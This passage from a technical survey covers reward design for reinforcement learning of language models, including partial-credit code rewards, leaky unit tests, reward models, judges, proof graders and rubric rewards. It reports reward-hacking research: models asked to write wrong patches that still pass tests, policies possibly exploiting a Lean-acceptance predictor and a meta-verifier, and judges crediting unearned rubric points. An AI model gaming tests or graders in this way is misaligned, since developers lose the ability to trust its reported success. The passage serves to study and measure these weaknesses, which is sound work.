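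*MiMo* plots both versions against a baseline but gives no numbers in its text, so it supports the design only weakly. *MiMo* inspired the reweighted reward that Li and colleagues tested. Because they had to guess at details that Xiaomi had not published, their disappointing result is not a failed replication.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a LiveCodeBench score of 61.0 when the reward is the plain pass rate and 59.2 when it is binary. This 1.8-point difference is the relevant result. The paper also cites a higher average reward during training in favour of partial credit, but that doesn't show that the programs are better, because a program's pass rate can never be lower than its binary reward.

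Fu and colleagues found a larger effect with a reward that depends on the order of the tests. The checker runs through them until the program fails, and the reward is the square of the share passed by then. If the program passes k of K tests before its first failure,

$$R = \left(\frac{k}{K}\right)^2$$

A program that fails only the last two of ten tests gets 0.64. One that fails only the first two gets 0, although its pass rate is also 0.8. Squaring makes later tests worth more, so passing the first test adds 0.01, while passing the tenth after the other nine adds 0.19. Fu and colleagues compared three rewards by training Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. The table gives its single-attempt accuracy on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

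| Reward used in training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Share passed before first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| That share squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Partial credit accounted for most of the improvement over binary rewards, and squaring added about two points. The binary run hardly improved on the untrained model, so it was a weak baseline.

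Wang and colleagues explain that the fraction of tests passed can be a poor reward even when every test is correct, because most tests are easy. On 53% of the problems in TACO, Qwen3-8B passed more than nine-tenths of the tests in over 80% of its attempts, before any training. A test that every attempt passes doesn't affect the advantages, because it adds the same amount to every reward. But the many tests that most attempts pass and a few fail can together outweigh the two or three that separate a correct method from an incorrect one.

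To keep easy tests from dominating the reward when they outnumber hard ones, VeRPO divides each test's weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate in the current group. If eight of ten tests are easy and two are hard, the plain pass rate gives the easy ones 80% of the reward. After the correction, the two sets count about equally, and a further factor then gives the hard ones more weight. VeRPO also adds a binary reward for passing every test.

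The following results come from training in which the policy had up to four attempts at each problem and received feedback from the tests between attempts.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench v6 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Plain pass rate | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Rebalanced pass rate | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Rebalanced pass rate plus binary (VeRPO) | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

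Partial credit accounts for 5.8 points of VeRPO's 8.8-point gain on Codeforces, a set of competition problems. VeRPO also gives a higher reward for solving a problem in fewer tries, and it still reached 34.7% with its partial-credit component removed. When the policy had only one try per problem, VeRPO's average lead over binary rewards was just 1.3 points.

### What would reconcile the results

Little evidence supports using the plain pass rate as a reward. It brought no lasting gain in the experiments by Li and colleagues and did worse than the binary reward on two of the three benchmarks in the table above. Only *Klear-Reasoner* reports a gain, a modest one in a single comparison. The larger gains come from rewards that give more weight to the last or hardest tests.

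But weighting tests by difficulty is not enough on its own, as Li and colleagues' reweighted run showed. Wang and colleagues found the same when they kept their difficulty factor but dropped the correction for the number of similar tests. That version did worse than the binary reward on three of five benchmarks. A hard test may carry three times the weight of an easy one and still contribute little to the total reward if there are twenty easy ones.

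The difficulty of the training problems probably matters as well. Partial credit can help most when fully correct programs are rare, and they seem to have been rarer in the studies where it helped. Wang and colleagues report that 60% to 70% of groups gave no update under binary rewards. In the study by Fu and colleagues, about 44% of all training prompts showed the policy an incorrect program it had written earlier and asked for a better one. By contrast, the binary-trained DeepSeek model in the comparison by Li and colleagues solved 77% of the training problems at least once in 16 attempts.

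The studies also use different measures. Fu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report accuracy with a single final answer, whereas the disadvantage Li and colleagues found appears mainly in pass@16. The same reward could raise single-answer accuracy and lower pass@16.

An experiment to separate these explanations would have to train the same model with binary, plain pass-rate, squared and rebalanced rewards, once on problems it sometimes solves and once on problems it almost always fails. Each run would need to continue until the model trained with the binary reward stopped improving, because the early lead from partial credit can fade. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much of a two-point difference is luck. If graded rewards did better than the binary reward only on the harder problems, the rarity of success would explain their advantage. If the plain pass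 rate did worse than the binary reward on both sets while the rebalanced reward did better, the difference would be due to the weighting.

### Wrong programs that pass every test

Any reward based on unit tests is only as accurate as the tests. Unit tests written by people mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because a program can be right on every tested input and wrong on others, whereas answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold, which lowered measured pass@k by as much as 28.9%.

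In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied how weak tests affect training. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same problems. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems with a binary reward from the original tests, and a second copy with a reward from the extra tests. Each version was trained five times, for 400 steps per run. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the comparison and a 1.5-point threshold for a meaningful difference before seeing any results.

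The original tests inflated the reward. The policy trained on them earned 8.37 points more during training than the policy trained on the extra tests, and about 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. But when Zhang scored both policies with extra tests on 292 new problems, the policy trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, even though the scoring should, if anything, have favoured it because it had trained on the same kind of test. The 90% confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.74, was well short of the threshold.

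The effect was small partly because many of the apparent errors were not errors. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and classed about 48% as truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input the problem did not allow or a resource limit. Counting every program that fails a stricter test suite as wrong can therefore overstate the number of wrong programs by a factor of two.

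Another reason is that training did not make the wrong programs more common. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed roughly constant. When a group's accepted programs include both a correct one and a wrong one, both receive the same advantage, so the reward does not favour the wrong one. The reward favours wrong programs only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

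Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found the same pattern of inflated rewards. Runs of 800 steps also showed no growth in the share of false positives, though the results for one model could not rule out a moderate rise. The design could not reliably detect differences below 1.5 points. Because the models were small and the problems short, the result does not show that weak tests are harmless for larger models or longer tasks.

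Zhang shows that a developer can find the problems with weak tests with little effort. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure closely predicted which problems' tests would later reward incorrect programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A few problems accounted for many of these errors, and repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of them.

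### Tests for whole software projects

The tasks used to train coding agents are longer. In a typical task, the model gets a real software project and a bug report and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Some tests check that the patch fixes the bug, and others check that it has not broken anything that worked before.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write incorrect patches that would still pass unit tests. On a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection, one model succeeded on roughly a fifth and a stronger one on more than half. Rajan counted a passing patch as a success only if it behaved differently from the reference solution when both were run. This can overcount successes, because a patch that behaves differently can still be correct. The models also saw part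 of the reference solution, and without it the stronger one succeeded on about a third of the tasks.

Those figures describe what a determined attacker can get past the tests. Rajan also examined patches that had passed their tests and gone into three public training sets, where errors are more likely to be honest mistakes than attacks. Rajan ran a sample from each set alongside the reference solutions, and model reviewers assessed the patches that behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. They judged roughly 2% to 7% of each sample to be wrong. In two cases the tests covered only unrelated changes that the original programmers had made at the same time, so a patch that did not address the bug report earned full reward. More tests would catch such errors but would not stop a policy from tampering with the tests.

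Tests can also reject correct patches. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. Tests written by language models are especially likely to do this. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the faulty patches, about 60% of the tests that ran failed on the reference solution. Some imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. A second model predicted whether each test would block its target patch, but only about half of its "yes" predictions were correct.

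A single defective test does more damage under the binary reward than under the pass rate. If one of ten tests rejects every correct program, only a program that reproduces the test's mistake can earn a binary reward of 1. Under the pass rate, a correct program still gets 0.9, more than a program that passes eight tests. Partial credit may help more with unreliable tests than with the carefully checked ones in LeetCodeDataset, but none of these studies compared the two rewards on deliberately damaged tests.

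Developers can catch many defective tests by running them on a known solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a later model in the MiMo series, describes this check for tasks that come with a reference patch. Tests for the bug must fail before the patch is applied and pass afterward, while tests of existing functions must pass both times. Xiaomi requires the same results in eight repeated runs, which screens out tests whose results vary on identical code.

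A test suite that accepts almost any program could still meet those requirements. Detecting this fault requires running the suite on incorrect programs as well as correct ones, so Rajan counts a new test as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and a known faulty patch fails it.

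## How do reward models and judges turn an answer into a score?

No rule can compare two written proofs, and rule-based checkers often fail on answers phrased in ordinary words. In these cases, developers can use a second language model to supply the reward. Some of these models output a number, and others write a verdict. How developers can convert that output to a score between 0 and 1 depends on the model's training data.

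### Scores learned from preferences

A preference-trained reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt, outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into the probability that the chosen response y_c beats the rejected response y_r:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

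The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, write the loss to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

If the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.1, the predicted probability is σ(2), or 0.88. Scores of 102.1 and 100.1 give the same probability and the same loss. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so training never fixes a zero point, which can vary from prompt to prompt. The best answer to one question and the worst answer to another may both score 3. The scores also have no natural limit, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further.

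GRPO can use such scores directly, because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant added to all of them. The missing zero point is a problem when a developer needs to know whether an answer is correct, because that requires one cut-off for every prompt.

A preference is also a poor guide to correctness when both responses in a pair are wrong, because one of them is still marked as better. For mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. Tao and colleagues note that most mathematical reward models are trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

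### Probabilities learned from right and wrong answers

An outcome reward model can also learn from single responses, each with a label c that is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model outputs a number z, the sigmoid turns it into a probability p = σ(z), and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here zero does have a meaning, since z = 0 corresponds to even odds. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct.

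That holds only for answers like those in the training data. Suppose half of the training answers were correct, and the model gives a new attempt 0.8, or odds of four to one. If only one in ten of the policy's attempts is correct, the starting odds are one to nine instead of one to one. If right and wrong attempts otherwise look as they did in training, the odds for this attempt fall to four to nine, and its true probability of being correct is about 0.31.

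### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which helps to locate an error but leaves the developer with many numbers instead of one. If the scores for T steps are s₁ to s_T, three common ways of combining them are

$$r_{\min} = \min_t s_t, \qquad r_{\text{prod}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad r_{\text{last}} = s_T$$

The choice can reverse the ranking of two solutions, for example when the first has four steps, one of them doubtful, and the second has twenty steps that all look sound.

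| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 in each of 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The product is higher for the solution with the doubtful step. This is the right ranking if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct given that all earlier steps were, because a 10% risk of error at each of twenty steps makes at least one error likely. But if the model never gives a step more than 0.9, longer solutions get lower products even when every step is correct. The minimum avoids this, but it gives the same score to a solution with one weak step and a solution with five equally weak steps. The last score is useful if the model has learned to assess the whole solution up to that point. Otherwise, it doesn't reflect the doubtful third step.

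Step labels are harder to produce than labels for final answers. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a public dataset. They also cite an experiment in which a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. The reward model had apparently rewarded wording as well as logic.

### Verdicts from a judge

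A judge returns its assessment as text. Many judges compare a response with a reference answer, as rule-based checkers do. In *VerifyBench*, Li and colleagues describe this as a function of the question Q, the response R and the reference answer A:

$$V = \mathcal{V}\big(H(Q,R),\, A\big) \in \{0,1\}$$

H stands for what the judge sees of the response. If H is only the boxed answer, the judge decides whether it means the same thing as the reference answer. If H is the full response, the judge can also consider the reasoning. A judge without a reference answer has a harder task, because it must work out for itself whether the response is correct.

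A judge's verdict of "correct" becomes 1 and "incorrect" becomes 0. Some judges failed to give a valid verdict when Li and colleagues limited them to eight tokens. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted an unreadable verdict as 0.5 in *Variation in Verification*.

The developer can get a finer score by reading the judge's probabilities instead of its words. Just before the verdict, the judge assigns a raw score, or logit, to every possible next token. If the logits for "correct" and "incorrect" are z₊ and z₋, the probability of "correct" between the two is

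$$p = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}} = \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

This is again a sigmoid of a difference. If the judge reasons before it answers, however, p depends on that reasoning and tends to be close to 0 or 1. The developer can instead sample several verdicts and use the fraction of "correct" verdicts as the score, which takes several times as much compute.

Judges tend to accept wrong answers, while answer checkers tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, in which a model-based verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

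### What each conversion loses

Developers use three main methods to bring an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1. They can apply a sigmoid, set a threshold, or rescale the scores within a group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$r_i' = \frac{r_i - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}$$

The table applies each method to the same four scores.

| Raw score | Sigmoid | Threshold at 5 | Rescaled within the group |
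|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9997 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.0 |

The sigmoid keeps the order but squeezes high scores together, so the gap between 8 and 4 shrinks to less than 0.02. Its output looks like a probability of correctness, but for a preference-trained score it isn't one, because the zero point is arbitrary. The threshold separates 6 from 4 but treats 4 and −2 as equal. It also makes the reward model behave like a checker, so researchers can count its false positives and false negatives.

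Rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between scores but not how high the scores are overall. If all four were ten points lower, the last column would be the same, so the best of four wrong attempts would still get a 1. One extreme score can also push the others closer together. If the −2 were −22, the scores 6 and 4 would become 0.93 and 0.87.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that GRPO's normalisation cancels any linear change to the rewards, so rescaling all the scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Rescaling matters when the developer combines the score with another reward. Tao and colleagues, for example, combine it with a rule-based checker's verdict by rescaling scores separately among the attempts the checker accepts and those it rejects.

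### A test on 750 hard-to-check answers

Tao and colleagues compared three rule-based checkers, a trained judge and a reward model on the same answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B each answer the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built to focus on false negatives. Two of the rule-based checkers come from the training library verl, and the third is the Math-Verify library called directly. The trained judge, general-verifier, compares an answer with the reference answer. AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematical reward model from Nvidia, scores a response without seeing the reference, so they counted an answer as accepted if its score reached a threshold.

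Recall is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The reported percentages imply about 386 correct and 364 wrong answers. The approximate counts in the last column are based on these totals.

| Verifier | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Accepted: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 39 / 1 |
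| math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 264 / 0 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 149 / 6 |
| general-verifier (judge) | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 191 / 23 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 354 / 169 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 325 / 122 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 285 / 87 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 241 / 66 |

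Tao and colleagues emphasise the reward model's high recall, which shows that it can recognise correct answers that rules miss. At threshold 1, it accepts about 90 more correct answers than verl's math_verify, but also 169 more wrong ones. At threshold 7, it accepts fewer correct answers than math_verify and more wrong ones (66 in total). The trained judge also accepts fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than math_verify, although it sees the reference answer.

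A higher threshold does not remove the reward model's confident mistakes. Of the wrong answers, 18.1% scored at least 7, so using a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities would give these answers rewards of at least 0.999.

The ranking may be partly due to the benchmark's focus on one checker's failures, which other checkers may not share. Tao and colleagues concluded from math_verify's results that the benchmark was not especially challenging, and added a second one for their later experiments.

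### One reward model, two sets of error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the errors of AceMath-7B-RM as well, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and found almost the reverse pattern.

| | 750 hard-to-check answers, threshold 1 | GSM8K, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.4% | 2.0% |
| Correct answers rejected | 8.3% | 39.2% |

The thresholds cannot explain the difference. On the same answers, a threshold of 0 would accept at least as many right and wrong answers as a threshold of 1, but on GSM8K the model accepted far fewer of both.

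The two tests used different kinds of answers. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by altering numbers in them, which can leave a visible error in the arithmetic. The wrong answers in the other test were mistakes made by language models, often with consistent reasoning around them. The many rejections of correct answers are harder to explain, since grade-school problems should be easy to assess. If the correct answers were the short solutions supplied with GSM8K, their style may have lowered their scores from a model trained on longer, machine-written responses.

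So a verifier's error rate depends on the answers it is tested on. To predict how a reward model will behave in training, a developer has to measure it on the policy's own answers. Training runs by El Mansouri and colleagues show that error rates measured on other answers can be misleading. On the same altered GSM8K answers, a second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones, which looks worse overall than AceMath-7B-RM. But a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 64.0% accuracy when trained with the RLHFlow model's thresholded scores and only 52.5% with AceMath's. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 1.7 points higher with the RLHFlow scores. These are single runs, but the larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

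The accuracy of judges that see a reference answer also depends on the test set. Li and colleagues tested xVerify-9B-C on about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, showing it only the boxed answers. Its accuracy was 89.1% overall, 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. If the four subjects count equally, its accuracy in mathematics was only about 79%, well below the 95% or more in the developers' own test.

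### Stronger models make errors that are harder to spot

Zhou and colleagues studied how a judge's errors depend on the model that wrote the answer. They had 15 models answer 2,347 mathematics problems and sets of knowledge and logic questions, and used the same models to judge the answers. The judges saw no reference answers. They wrote out their reasoning and then gave a verdict, which the researchers compared with the known solution.

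When the answering model was stronger, the judges accepted a slightly larger share of its correct answers and a far larger share of its wrong ones. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B (true-negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17).

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the models make. A weak model contradicts itself or makes a calculation error, which the judge detects. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well. Another language model, asked to look for surface errors, found fewer in stronger models' solutions.

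Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the drop. Suppose a strong model is right 95% of the time and the key wrongly fails 1% of its correct answers. About 16% of the answers marked wrong would then be correct, and the judge would be right to accept them. For a model that is right half the time, the figure would be 1%. Zhou and colleagues used a language model alongside Math-Verify to reduce such errors, and many would have to remain to produce a fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

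On difficult problems, judges made a different error and rejected correct answers. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, but their own solutions to hard problems were often wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard group. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from the same study showing that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Stronger judges did little better on hard mathematics problems, where the average of the acceptance rate on correct answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones levelled off at about 0.65.

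A policy gets better at answering as it trains, so a fixed judge may miss more and more of its errors. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than successive stages of one. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports measurements taken during training, using models that predict whether Lean will accept a proof. By step 250, the false-positive rate had reached 74.1% for one of the weaker predictors and 99.6% for another. According to the paper, this is consistent with a policy learning to exploit the predictor's mistakes, which would be a problem in addition to errors becoming subtler.

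### Graders for written proofs

Proofs in ordinary language need a grader that can assess an argument, and they are well suited to partial credit. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs. The model lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

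Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs on this scale, and the grader learned by reinforcement learning to match them. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader's own reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A grader that gives a perfect proof 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it 0 earns nothing. This formula encourages caution when the grader is uncertain. If a grader assigns probabilities of 40% to a score of 0, 20% to 0.5 and 40% to 1, its expected reward is 0.6 for answering 0.5 but only 0.5 for answering 0 or 1. A middle score can therefore mean that the proof is nearly sound or that the grader is uncertain.

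The formula can also reward a grader that gives a flawed proof the right score but invents the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate. Because the meta-verifier produced those ratings, some of the gain may come from the grader learning to write analyses that get high ratings without being more accurate.

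The grader's score then served as the main part of the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader on the new proofs. To label a proof, they generated many independent analyses and used the meta-verifier to check those that gave the lowest score. If it confirmed enough of them, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds. The finished system used a large amount of computation per problem. Human experts assessed its best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

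A grader can also work from a separate marking scheme for each problem. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write 7-point schemes for about 5,000 problems. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats, and lists claims that earn nothing. GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been specially trained as a grader, then graded each attempt against the scheme, and GRPO used the score as the reward. In preliminary tests, GPT-OSS-20B graded nearly as well as a model six times its size. Qwen3 models could not apply all the schemes reliably.

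Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on the DeepSeek design to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs. They also measured how much using several verdicts can reduce a grader's errors when the finished system searches for a proof. Three versions of Nemotron each graded 300 proofs eight times: the general release (GA), one trained further by reinforcement learning (RL) and one fine-tuned on examples (SFT). A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

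| Panel | Score-1 verdicts needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and SFT | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous panel accepted very few wrong proofs but rejected four out of five correct ones. We would expect a unanimous rule to reject many correct proofs. If each verdict independently had a 90% chance of approving a correct proof, all 16 would approve it only 19% of the time. The rule suits a search, where a rejected proof can still be improved but a wrongly accepted one ends the work on that problem. As a binary training reward, it would give 0 to most correct proofs. The panel's error rates apply to a sample with many difficult, high-scoring proofs and would differ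 on an ordinary set of attempts.

Adding verdicts does not help when the graders make the same mistake. The panel accepted one proof that relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and the three versions gave it full marks in all 24 verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for judges in general, in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as those of two independent judges.

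The same problem appeared when human graders marked the system's work at the 2026 IMO. The internal panel of models and the outside jury of models both estimated about 32 points out of 42, but the official score was 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The whole difference came from two problems where both groups gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each.

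## Where can the score come from when there is no checker or no trusted answer?

Two good pieces of medical advice can have almost no sentences in common, so no program can compare them with a reference answer. For some problems, nobody has worked out the answer. In these cases, developers take the score from a list of criteria, from the probability that the policy gives to a known answer, or from agreement among the policy's own attempts.

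### A weighted checklist

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric can also list faults, in which case a response earns the points by avoiding them.

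One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq, but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. Three of the rubric's seven criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
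| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | met | not met |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 2 | met | met |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

If response B recommends the full 780 mEq, it gets a reward of 0.5 for dangerous advice. If the group's average reward is below 0.5, response B has a positive advantage and training reinforces it. One wrong verdict on the first criterion would raise its reward to 1.

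Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with GRPO. Their best results came from a variant in which the judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. This was also easier than tuning weights by hand. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on ratings given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, it scored up to 7% higher. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the gain there may reflect that model's grading biases.

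Much of the benefit came from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a separate HealthBench experiment, ratings without a rubric led to a score of 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised it to 31.7%. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them. Weighting the criteria did not help, since a policy trained without the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them.

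### Wrong verdicts and badly written rubrics

A rubric reward can mislead if the judge misapplies a criterion or the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and had three stronger models grade the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 updates, they calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for that all three stronger models rejected.

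| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical / science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on only about one medical criterion in six, yet most of the score gains it later gave the policy were undeserved. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a simpler figure, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. That figure includes errors the judge would have made even on the untrained policy, whereas the measure used by Mahmoud and colleagues isolates what training adds.

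The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. They accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion, credited a claim that the response never made, or accepted something that was only on the same topic as the criterion. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some of them.

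The better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can mislead. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content.

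HealthBench scores kept rising during the same run, but HealthBench also puts about three-quarters of its weight on what a response should include, so it may well miss the same problems. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and their evidence that the rubrics caused the decline is correlational.

Instruction following allows a more controlled test, because a program can check requirements such as "exactly three bullet points". In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward equal to the fraction of checklist items that a judge marked as met. They varied the judge and the checklist independently and used exact program checks to score the trained models on IFEval. The model scored 73.9% before this training, and the table gives scores after 200 updates.

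| Who wrote the checklist | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Nobody: the true requirements from the dataset | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training directly on the exact program's verdicts reached 87.2%. With the true requirements as the checklist, even the smaller judge came within 1.3 points of that, so the checklist accounts for most of the shortfall in the first row. A stronger judge helped most when the checklist was poor. Medical rubrics can't be checked against a complete list of true requirements, so their omissions are harder to find.

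Dash and colleagues also compared the checklist with a single verdict on the whole response. The checklist averages several verdicts, which cancels some of the judge's random errors but gives partial credit to responses that fail a requirement. After 500 updates, the checklist led by 3.4 points with GPT-OSS-20B and trailed by 0.6 with GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging seems to be worth this drawback mainly when the judge is unreliable.

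### The probability of the reference answer

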